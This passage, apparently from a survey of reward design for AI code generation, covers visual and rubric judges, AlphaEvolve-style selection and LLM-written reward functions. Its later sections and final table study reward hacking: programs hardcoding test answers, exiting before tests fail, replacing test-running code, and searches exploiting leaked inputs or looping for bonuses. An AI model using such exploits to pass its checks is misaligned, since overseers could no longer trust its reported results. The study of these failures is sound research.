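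Charts have enough structure for a more detailed comparison. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. Their evaluator extracts the text, bars, lines and other shapes from the original and the reproduction, then matches the parts of one to those of the other. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for text, layout, style and colour. Because the evaluator compares colours between matched parts, swapping the colours of two bars lowers the score even if the overall mix of colours is unchanged.

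The table gives the rank correlation between each of three evaluators and human judgements of 200 charts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Evaluator | One or two panels | Four or more panels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | 0.425 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.712 | 0.321 |
| ViCo's comparison of parts | 0.724 | 0.458 |

On simple charts, ViCo's evaluator only matches GPT-4o, though it costs much less to run. On crowded charts, none of the three evaluators predicts people's judgments well.

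### Lists of criteria

RULER replaces the single score with a list of six items written for each instruction. For the lighthouse, the items might include a visible lamp, a tower that stands on the ground, and a consistent style. A vision-language model checks the rendered picture against each item, and the reward is the weighted total. The method derives the list from the instruction alone, so it needs no target pictures or human ratings.

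Training with this reward raised the average score from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons. The scores and the reward both come from the same kind of list, so the gains are better evidence that the model learned to satisfy such lists than that people like its pictures more.

*PrismaCoder* (2026) scores the code and the rendered image against separate lists. For charts drawn from text, each list counts for half the score, and code that fails to run earns 0. In an experiment with Python plots, scoring with lists led to a result 6.91 points higher on the ChartMimic benchmark than asking a judge for a score directly. PrismaCoder also adds an overall visual score to catch faults that the judge can see only by viewing the whole page beside a reference.

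Lists also help people agree. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to choose the better of two web pages or declare a tie. Two experts agreed on 65% of pairs without a list and on 92% with one. However, some of the disagreement without a list may have reflected real differences in taste, which the list settles in advance.

Six yes-or-no items with equal weight also allow only seven possible scores, so several attempts in a GRPO group may tie. Different weights or more items make ties less likely.

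### Preferences between pairs

Choosing between two web pages is easier than scoring one out of 100. The WebDevJudge test has 654 pairs of pages, and the table shows how often each judge matched the experts' label. A judge that always gave the most common label would match the experts on 42% of pairs.

| Judge | Scoring each page separately | Comparing the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.0% | 66.4% |
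| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Human experts | – | 84.6% |

The separate scores in the table use scales from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues found that yes-or-no checklists did substantially better than these scales when the judge read one page at a time, but made little difference when the judge compared two pages directly.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, so the designer must convert preferences into scores. One way is to use the share of comparisons that each attempt wins within its group. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. The alternative is to train a reward model on many stored preferences, usually under the assumption that

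$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

where $r$ is the score the reward model learns to assign. A difference of 1 then means that $x$ wins about 73% of the time. After training, the reward model needs only one call per attempt, but it can be wrong about work unlike the pairs it learned from.

### ReLook

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a visual judge inside the loop. The model writes web pages, drawings and small games in HTML, CSS, JavaScript and SVG.

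1. The model writes a page, and can then ask for feedback.
2. A browser in a sandbox runs the page and takes screenshots when it has loaded, one second later and two seconds later.
3. A critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reads the request, the code and all three screenshots. It returns one score and written suggestions.
4. The model revises the page. The loop accepts the revision only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far.
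5. If the revision isn't better, the model tries again, up to ten times. If all ten fail, the run ends with the best page.

The reward for a run is the average score of its accepted pages, or zero if any required screenshot is invalid. A length factor reduces the reward for outputs between 12,000 and 14,000 tokens and sets it to zero for longer ones. During training, the share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% to about 80%.

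Li and colleagues first tried a penalty for revisions that made the page worse. The model then asked for feedback less often, because a run with no revisions can't incur the penalty. The acceptance rule removes that incentive, because an accepted page scores higher than every earlier one and so always raises the average. In the lighthouse run, the loop would reject the third picture, and the accepted scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 would give a reward of 0.47.

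However, the rule depends on a reliable critic, because the loop doesn't rescore accepted pages. If the scores were pure noise, at least one of ten new pages would outscore the first page 91% of the time. Some of the apparent progress within a run may therefore be luck.

The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the scores out of 100 in the first three columns, and the last column shows the share of web tasks that passed ordinary tests.

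| Version | Mixed visual tasks | SVG | Games | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.59 | 17.70 | 20.62 | 65.00% |
| Visual reward, no revision loop | 24.89 | 18.87 | 22.14 | 63.25% |
| ReLook, no critic at test time | 25.44 | 18.92 | 23.05 | 67.50% |
| ReLook with critic at test time | 27.88 | 20.92 | 26.72 | 67.50% |

On the mixed tasks, full ReLook scores 3.0 points higher than the version without a loop, but 2.4 of those points come from the large critic's comments at test time. Without those comments, the loop adds 0.55 points. The critic also increases the time per task from 18 seconds to 123.

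Adding the parts of the method one at a time raised the score by 3.3 points for the visual reward, 1.0 for the zero-reward rule and 2.0 for the acceptance rule. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred ReLook's page on 50 and the untrained model's on 20, and found no difference on 30.

### Three evaluators for a web page

A web page can look good in a screenshot even if none of its buttons work. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) therefore combines three evaluators.

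- A syntax checker gives 1 for valid HTML and −1 otherwise. The other evaluators run only if the page passes.
- GPT-5 scores a full-page screenshot, with up to 40 points for following the instruction, 30 for appearance and readability, and 30 for structure.
- An agent based on GPT-4o lists the page's most important interactive elements and tries up to three of them during training. It compares screenshots from before and after each action, and gives a point if the page responded correctly.

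The weights are 0.1 for syntax, 0.8 for the screenshot and 0.1 for interaction. Xiao and colleagues limited the agent to a few prominent elements, partly because it sometimes fails to operate a page that works.

They first trained two models on 358,000 examples of plots and web pages, then used GRPO with this reward on 20,000 requests for pages. The table compares different second stages for the 4-billion-parameter model. Their benchmark, OpenDesign, has 840 requests.

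| Second stage | Screenshot score out of 100 | Successful interactions per page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| Further training on the best of several samples | 79.3 | 0.71 |
| GRPO, with a judge that reads only the code | 79.0 | 0.71 |
| GRPO, with the three evaluators | 81.9 | 1.04 |

The gain in interactions is large for a signal with a weight of only 0.1. But OpenDesign uses the same screenshot judge and the same agent as the training reward, so the last row partly measures how well the model learned to raise their scores. OpenDesign's ranking of ten other models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with a public leaderboard based on votes. That supports using the benchmark for models that, unlike this one, weren't trained on scores from its judge and agent.

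People also compared the models' pages for 100 requests, which is a more independent check. The trained model won more than 55% of comparisons with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Xiao and colleagues don't report a human comparison of the models in the last two rows of the table, so these results don't show whether people thought the three evaluators improved the pages.

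### What a round of self-criticism adds

In each round of ViCo, the model writes a critique of its current chart and then writes new code. If the new chart is better, the critique may have found the fault, or the model may have fixed it by chance. ViCo distinguishes these cases by sampling what would have happened otherwise.

1. With the critique in place, the model writes eight alternative programs. The average value of these programs is $Q(h, c)$, where $h$ is the history and $c$ the critique.
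2. With an empty critique, which tells the model to write code without any diagnosis, it writes eight more. Their average is $Q(h, \varnothing)$.
3. The two advantages are

$$A_{\text{critique}} = Q(h,c) - Q(h,\varnothing), \qquad A_{\text{code}} = Q(h,c,a) - Q(h,c)$$

Here $Q(h,c,a)$ is the value of the program $a$ that the model wrote. A program's value is its reward in that round plus a second network's estimate of later rewards.

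Suppose programs with an empty critique score 0.50 on average and programs that follow the critique score 0.60. If the actual program scores 0.72, the critique gets +0.10 and the code gets +0.12. If the model ignores a good critique and writes a program that scores 0.45, the critique still gets +0.10 and the code gets −0.15. The two advantages always add up to the actual program's score minus the average score with an empty critique.

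Before this training, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best results from its own search. During that search, another model checked whether each program implemented its critique, and any program that failed the check received no reward.

| Version of ViCo, 8B model | ChartMimic score | Programs that ran on RealChart2Code |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 77.1 | 96.5% |
| Full method | 81.5 | 98.8% |
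| No comparison with alternatives | 75.1 | 47.1% |
| No separate credit for the critique | 77.0 | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as judge instead of ViCo's evaluator | 72.3 | 94.1% |

Without the comparisons, reinforcement learning left the model worse than the warm-up alone. Results also depended heavily on the evaluator. With the small judge model (last row), the reward soon rose almost to its maximum while independent scores stayed low. The method takes a lot of compute because each round needs 16 extra programs. It has so far been tested only on copying charts, where every program is easy to score against a reference.

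### From a visual fault to a line of code

When a chart's legend covers its data, a low score doesn't show which of the 60 lines of code to change. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) traces such faults back to the code. Its method, Visual-SDPO, trains one model in two roles.

1. As the student, the model writes code from the request alone.
2. A renderer draws the result, and a detector marks the regions with faults such as overlaps or clipped text.
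3. As the teacher, the same model also receives the rendered image or a table of its faults. It doesn't write new code, but computes how likely it would now be to choose each token of the student's code.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with more weight on the statements that drew the faulty regions.

The rendered image thus serves as privileged information. To link regions to code, the system records which statement creates each chart element, web-page element or slide shape, along with its position on the canvas. The weight of statement $s$ is

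$$w_s = 1 + (\alpha-1)\max_{i,\,b}\,\text{IoU}(b, d_i)$$

where $b$ is a region that the statement drew, $d_i$ is a faulty region and $\alpha$ is the largest possible weight. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With $\alpha = 5$, a legend whose region has an IoU of 0.5 with the fault gives its statement a weight of 3. An import statement draws nothing and keeps a weight of 1.

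The statement whose output overlaps a visible fault most isn't always the one that caused it. If a box is too narrow and clips a line of text, the text may overlap the faulty region most, even though the box is what needs to change. Giving extra weight to the wrong statement does limited harm, because the teacher's probabilities still determine the direction of the update.

Visual-SDPO also uses GRPO with a reward that multiplies success in running by visual quality. The table compares training methods for Qwen3-VL-8B.

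| Training | Charts | Web pages | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 72.1 | 49.5 |
| Example programs | 73.6 | 77.0 | 52.8 |
| Teacher that reads the reference code | 77.0 | 78.6 | – |
| GRPO with a visual reward | 76.2 | 80.0 | 58.2 |
| Visual-SDPO | 78.6 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

On average, Visual-SDPO matched GRPO's final results with 29% as many generated programs. For web pages, it improved most over GRPO in positioning elements and matching blocks of content, where tracing should help most. But Dong reports no run with equal weights on all statements, so the results don't separate the benefit of tracing from the benefit of a teacher that sees the image.

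### How far model judges agree with people

In the code-aesthetics study, ten people and a GPT judge compared 200 pairs of pages. The judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 68.7% of the time. These figures don't show that the judge has better taste, because a judge that always picked the consensus choice could produce both. If there are no ties and each person independently picks the consensus choice 80.9% of the time, two people agree with probability 0.809² + 0.191² = 0.69, almost exactly the observed rate.

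*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds a similar effect in judgements of code summaries. On the items where people disagreed most, model judges appeared to do much better than people, but a person placed in the judge's role showed the same advantage. Across all items, the models scored below a matched human baseline in nearly every comparison. On code readability, the three strongest models did too.

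How well model judges agree with people depends heavily on the kind of work. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), judges checked software specifications against yes-or-no criteria. They agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of the criteria, and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) compared a judge with people on workplace tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.79 for text but −0.26 for visual work. With only 24 visual items, the negative sign could be due to chance. A second model's visual scores correlated at 0.87 with the first judge's, so agreement between two models is poor evidence that either one agrees with people.

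Results for the same judge can conflict too. Li and colleagues cite a study in which ReLook's critic agreed with experts on more than 90% of front-end tasks, yet the same model matched only 50.0% of WebDevJudge's labels when it scored pages separately. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and WebDevJudge counts ties, which separate scores rarely reproduce. The lower figure is still a reason for caution because ReLook's reward uses separate scores.

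Several biases make these errors systematic.

- **Order.** When Li and colleagues swapped the two pages, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on about one pair in six, despite an instruction to ignore the order. Close pairs weren't the main cause, since ties were no more common among these cases.
- **Length.** In text experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a GRPO-trained model won 57.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A correction for length reduced this to 48.7%.
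- **Familiar style.** *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own output, and that the preference extends to other text they find familiar. The code-aesthetics project is exposed to this bias because GPT-5 wrote some of the example pages, chose between competing ones and later supplied the reward.
- **Literal reading.** WebDevJudge's models often rejected a page that met a requirement in an unexpected way, such as a rating row with a different label.

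Having the judge read each pair in both orders corrects for order bias, and a length limit or correction helps with length bias. Using a different model for the final evaluation, as ReLook does, reduces the risk that a model scores better only because it learned one judge's biases. It doesn't help with biases that both judges share.

### Animation, games and 3D scenes

A still image can't show whether an animation moves properly. ReLook's three screenshots show some movement, but a lamp that flashes once a second would look the same in all of them. A recording would avoid this problem but take more compute. Music written as code would also need a recording, and a judge that can assess a whole piece.

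Scoring a game requires playing it. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 200 browser games in eight genres, each with a list of behaviours that should occur during play. One agent plays the finished game and checks whether the listed behaviours occur. During development, a second agent plays each version and suggests changes without seeing the list, so its advice can't just repeat the grading criteria. The second agent's priorities varied considerably with the underlying model.

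*WebUIProof* (2026) turns such interaction into a training reward for web pages. It adds together a visual score, the success rate of an agent's clicks and form entries, and a small bonus for features such as components that respond to events. The bonus discourages pages that only look finished, but it could also reward features nobody requested.

Agents that test a web page by using it make different errors from models that read its code. On 502 small checks in WebDevJudge, the agent was right 82.4% of the time when it reported that a feature worked, but it found only 70.3% of the working features. GPT-4.1, reading the code, found 90.0% of the working features but was right only 72.1% of the time when it reported that one worked. Accepting a feature if either evaluator approved it raised agreement with experts from 65.0% to 66.2%.

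OpenDesign's requests include 3D scenes (14.6%) and games (13.6%). Its agent can click and press arrow keys but can't drag, so it can test the rotation of a 3D model only if the page has buttons for it. When the agent fails for this reason, a working scene gets a lower score.

### Novelty depends on the archive

A designer may want each picture to differ from earlier ones. A novelty reward can measure the average distance from a new work $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in an archive $A$ of earlier works:

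$$N(x,A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in \text{near}_k(x,A)} d(x,y)$$

Suppose the distance is the difference in average brightness and $k = 1$. If the archive contains two daytime lighthouses with brightness 0.80 and 0.90, a night scene at 0.20 earns 0.60. If the archive also has a dusk scene at 0.25, the same night scene earns only 0.05. Because the reward depends on the archive, the archive belongs in the state, and the state summary should at least describe the pictures in it.

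An archive that grows throughout training also makes the reward for a given picture fall over time, so old value estimates become too high. In GRPO, every attempt in a group should be scored against the same copy of the archive. Otherwise, if two pictures were similar, the first to finish would get a higher reward.

Rewarding novelty can also reward noise. If every pixel in two images is a random grey value between 0 and 1, their mean squared difference is about 0.167, so a new noise image is about that far from every noise image already in the archive, however many there are. Two careful drawings of a lighthouse that differ by 0.2 over a quarter of the canvas have a mean squared difference of only 0.01. SVG has a built-in noise filter with a seed number, so a model could earn the larger reward repeatedly by changing one digit of the seed.

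Measuring distance in features that reflect what a picture shows makes it harder to get a high novelty score with random noise, because two patches of noise then count as similar. Multiplying novelty by quality also helps, since noise should score near zero on quality.

### Keeping variety during training

Training on quality alone tends to make a model repeat itself. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes this narrowing as widely documented for models trained to maximize a single number. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, counters it by comparing the attempts within a group. A classifier decides whether two attempts have the same meaning, and the reward is

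$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{\text{number of other attempts that differ from } i}{G-1}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality score and $G$ the group size. No archive is necessary, but the reward now depends on what else the policy tends to write.

Suppose three of four attempts show a striped tower at noon and score 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60, while the fourth shows the view from the lamp room and scores 0.50. Each striped tower differs from only one of the other three attempts, so it keeps a third of its score, and the rewards are 0.23, 0.22 and 0.20. The fourth differs from all three and keeps its full 0.50, so training favours the lowest-scoring attempt. It would have come last with a score of 0.10, but with 0.25 it would still have beaten the 0.70 picture. That gives up a lot of quality for variety when the user receives only one picture.

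Li and colleagues tested DARLING on text. The first column below shows the average number of distinct answers among several responses to the same prompt, and the second shows the win rate corrected for length.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Distinct answers | Win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Quality only, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Quality times new word sequences | 3.59 | 53.8% | – |
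| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

DARLING kept the original variety and raised quality, probably because training could draw on a wider range of attempts. DARLING leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and restoring it reduced the number of distinct answers to 3.35. Language models judged the quality, so their biases affect the last two columns.

Mathematical answers can be checked without a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING reached 26.9% accuracy on four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Rewarding new four-word sequences lowered accuracy to 22.5%, below GRPO. The model often earned that reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

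A reward for the variety of the group as a whole can cancel out in GRPO. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that one method of this kind, DQO, gives every attempt in the group the same variety reward. If a designer simply added a shared reward like this to the quality scores, GRPO's baseline would subtract it. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead trains the model to respond differently to mode tokens, which are symbols in the prompt that each call for a different kind of answer. In a drawing loop, that would let the system request several distinct lighthouses without making each attempt's reward depend on an archive.

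## Loops that use scores to select programs without training the model

A loop can improve its programs without changing the model's weights. It uses the score to choose which programs to keep, which ones to show the model before its next attempt, and what feedback to put in the prompt.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions a computer can grade. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps.

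1. It picks a parent program from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and the user's instructions.
3. A language model writes an edit, which lists pieces of the parent's code and their replacements. The original system used a fast model for most edits and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
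4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests, so that weak programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the store with its results.

According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the store ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some when it is full. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as examples of features that help keep the store varied. Without that variety, the search could get stuck making small changes to one early successful program.

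*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a decision process in which the state is a program, the action is an edit and the reward is the evaluator's score. But the next prompt also draws on other stored programs, so the full state is all the stored programs and their scores. The model is given only a small sample of these.

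The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method. The evaluator rounded the entries of each candidate solution to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the method was exact.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 of them and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a solution. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score was that of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates using little compute.

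### How selection differs from training

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an evaluator that overrates every program by the same amount does no harm if the loop only keeps the best one, because the ranking stays the same. The sizes of the scores do matter if the loop favours parent programs in proportion to their scores, or if the model's prompt includes the scores. Very coarse scores also give a search little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues, working on a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, scored the distances between cylinders and got better results, faster, than they expected from counting the pairs that touched.

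In a search, the variety of ideas can matter more than their average quality. Georgiev and colleagues found that a strong model alone sometimes did worse than a mixture that included a cheaper model, whose ideas were worse on average but more varied.

The drawback is that a search for the best score is also a search for the evaluator's mistakes. If a fraction $q$ of the model's programs exploit a fault and get the top score, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent programs does so is

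$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.001$, a single program rarely exploits the fault, and the fault hardly affects the average score. But the best of 1,000 programs exploits it 63% of the time, and the best of 5,000 does so 99% of the time. In an evolutionary loop the problem can grow faster, because a program that exploits the fault becomes a parent and an example for later programs.

Selection can make an exploit much more common while keeping the KL divergence from the original model small. Wahi cites a proof that picking the best of $n$ outputs changes their distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 programs. Within that limit, the exploit can still go from 0.1% of outputs to 63%.

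Noise causes a similar error. If noise gives the scores of 1,000 equally good programs a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will appear about 0.16 better than it is. The final program therefore needs a new evaluation outside the loop. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes such an evaluation. AlphaEvolve modified a program that ran for about five hours and returned a bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. A separate program then recomputed the final bound in exact fractions, so that rounding errors could not have produced it.

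Some newer systems combine selection and training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, a 2026 method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that also updates the model's weights during the search. TTT-Discover adapts the weights to one problem, so it matters less if the model gets worse at other problems. But exploits are harder to remove, because deleting an exploiting program from the store doesn't undo the training on its score.

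### A search that exploited its evaluator

Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry. Some shapes defined by equations have singular points, such as a point where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove these points by repeating an operation. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that eventually has to fall. AlphaEvolve wrote candidate ranking functions, and the evaluator simulated the process on a set of test shapes and counted violations.

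In the first few runs, the programs used information about time that Bérczi had accidentally left in their input, such as the number of new surfaces the process had created so far. Because that number indicates how long the process has been running, a program can use it to produce falling ranks without measuring whether the shape is getting simpler.

Bérczi then limited the input to a fixed list of features of the current shape and checked that identical inputs always gave identical ranks. Some perfect scores also came from weak tests. One function had no violations on 71 test shapes, but Bérczi found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. After Bérczi enlarged the set to 100 harder cases, including the counterexamples, a new search found a function with no violations. The project took about eleven experiments, and most of the work went into the evaluator and its tests.

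Georgiev and colleagues report the same tendency more generally. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator can check only a finite number of points. A search can find functions that pass at those points but dip below zero between them.

### When the program is a reward function

The program that a loop selects can itself be a reward function for another learner. Eureka, a 2023 system, selects reward functions for training simulated robots. A language model reads the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward functions, as Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Eureka trains a controller with each one, keeps the best function, and gives the model a written report of how each part of the reward changed during training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) state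 in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* that Eureka generates 16 functions in each of five rounds.

There are two evaluators here, one inside the other. The loop looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r F(\mathcal{L}(r))$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the controller trained with reward function $r$, and $F$ measures how well that controller does the real task, for example how fast the robot runs. A reward function can't win by giving out large numbers, because $F$ ignores them. The protection is only as good as $F$, which in Eureka comes from a person. Cardenoso and Caarls have language models derive $F$ from a description of the task. This saves work but gives up the independent check. They also found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs.

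*RF-Agent*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), organizes the search as a tree. Each node stores a reward function, the idea behind it, its score $F$ and the training feedback. The language model can change a function's parts, adjust their weights, combine it with high-scoring functions, reason about the versions that led to it, or try something different. To decide where to continue, the system follows the child $c$ with the highest value of

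$$\frac{Q(c)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + \sigma(v(c))\right)$$

$Q(c)$ reflects the scores of the node and its descendants. It moves towards the value of the best child, so a poor function's value rises when it leads to a good one. $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ put $Q$ on a common scale, and $N$ counts visits to the child and to its parent $p$. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely visited. The last term is the language model's estimate of how promising the function is, scaled by a softmax $\sigma$. Because $\lambda$ shrinks during the search, this estimate matters most early on, when nearly every function scores close to zero.

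Gao and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated control tasks. The table covers seven of them, with GPT-4o writing the reward functions. A score of 0 matches the result of training directly on $F$, and 1 matches the result of training on reward functions written by experts. The last column is calculated from the published task scores.

| Method | Average of seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
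|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve, an evolutionary method | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent leads either way, but one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, accounts for more than half of its average. The expert reward hardly worked on that task, so small differences in success produced large ratios. RF-Agent also had a clear overall lead on the other ten tasks, which use two robot hands. The search takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs a training run, and the search on those ten tasks allowed up to 512 candidates.

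### Repeated bonuses and their repair

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines what goes wrong in reward functions written by language models. In one test, an agent in a small grid world had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting these rewards and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The paper calls this reward flooding. The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

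The repair starts with a 500-episode trial. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system sends the language model a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model then revises the function, for up to three rounds. The function can store what has already happened in an episode, so a revised version can give each bonus only once.

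The table gives success rates on this task and on a second one with a key and a corridor. Without any added reward, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time on the first task and 11.7% on the second.

| What the language model receives | Key and door | Key and corridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
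| The same, plus a diagnosis of this function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain came from the general list of faults. The further gain from diagnosing the particular function was too small to distinguish from noise. When the first attempt also got the list and a full description of the environment, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2% on the two tasks without revision, and 99.9% on both with revision. Across three language models and two tasks, revision raised the average success rate in five of six cases and lowered it in one, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Picking the best of three functions reached 92.3% on the first task, so selection alone accounts for much of the gain.

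The diagnosis can also make the reward function worse. Simulated running tasks have no success condition, so the recorded success rate was always zero while rewards were around 2,000. The warning appeared every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward function.

Sun and colleagues check whether a reward function scores successful recorded runs above failed ones, which takes less compute because it needs no new training. They compare the average reward per step, because successful runs end early and would otherwise score below long failures. But a learner maximizes the total, so this check can miss reward flooding. Suppose a successful run takes 50 steps, 30 of them forward, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. With the bonus of 0.02 per forward step, it totals 1.60, or 0.032 per step. A run of 500 steps in circles, 400 of them forward, totals 8.00 but only 0.016 per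 step. The function passes the check, although it gives five times as much total reward for walking in circles.

### Self-revision and rising scores

Tests and simulators measure something outside the language model, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which one model both wrote and judged. The model revised 23 college application essays five times each, under four settings. Before each revision, it scored the essay and suggested changes. Three people rated every version by the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

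With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both the judge's scores and the human ratings kept rising for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings either stopped rising after one revision or fell. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. In a loop like the lighthouse one, it is therefore safer to pick the final program with a fresh copy of the judge that sees only the brief and the picture.

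The evidence on newer models is less direct, since it lacks human ratings of repeated revisions. Wahi describes a 2026 loop that revised a prompt for finding defects. A model judge's pass rate for the written explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reported defects were no more likely to be real. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that tuning a judge can mislead in the same way. One judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

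In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about mathematics answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A similar gap between approval and correctness appeared without training when a judge selected among several programs. Making the judge commit to its own answer before judging cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This remedy suits problems with one right answer, unlike drawing tasks.

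*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested judges on sections of academic papers. The judges preferred text by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to the published human-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The paper counts this preference as an error because experts wrote the originals, but some of the model versions may have been better. The results show that judges can still be misled when they evaluate newer models' work, but they don't show whether repeated self-revision by the latest models still raises scores without improving human ratings.

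## How generated programs exploit the reward, and how exploits are caught

While a generated program runs, it may be able to read the expected answers, change the tests or interfere with the clock that times it. An essay or a drawing can get an undeserved score only by misleading whoever judges it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 boat-racing agent that circled the course collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. That agent could exploit only the rules of its game, whereas a program that shares a machine with its evaluator can sometimes rewrite the scoring itself.

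The risk depends on what the language allows. The lighthouse loop's SVG files can do little besides draw, but a Python program can do anything its user account permits.

### What an exploit corrupts

| Target | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | the program gives right answers only where the tests look | `second_largest` returns stored answers for the lists in its tests |
| The measurement | the evaluator records a wrong time or output | a program ends before the tests can report a failure |
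| The evaluator | the program changes the code or files that compute the score | a program replaces the function that runs its tests |
| The evaluator's secrets | the model finds answers that someone left within reach | an agent copies the developers' fix from a later version of the project |

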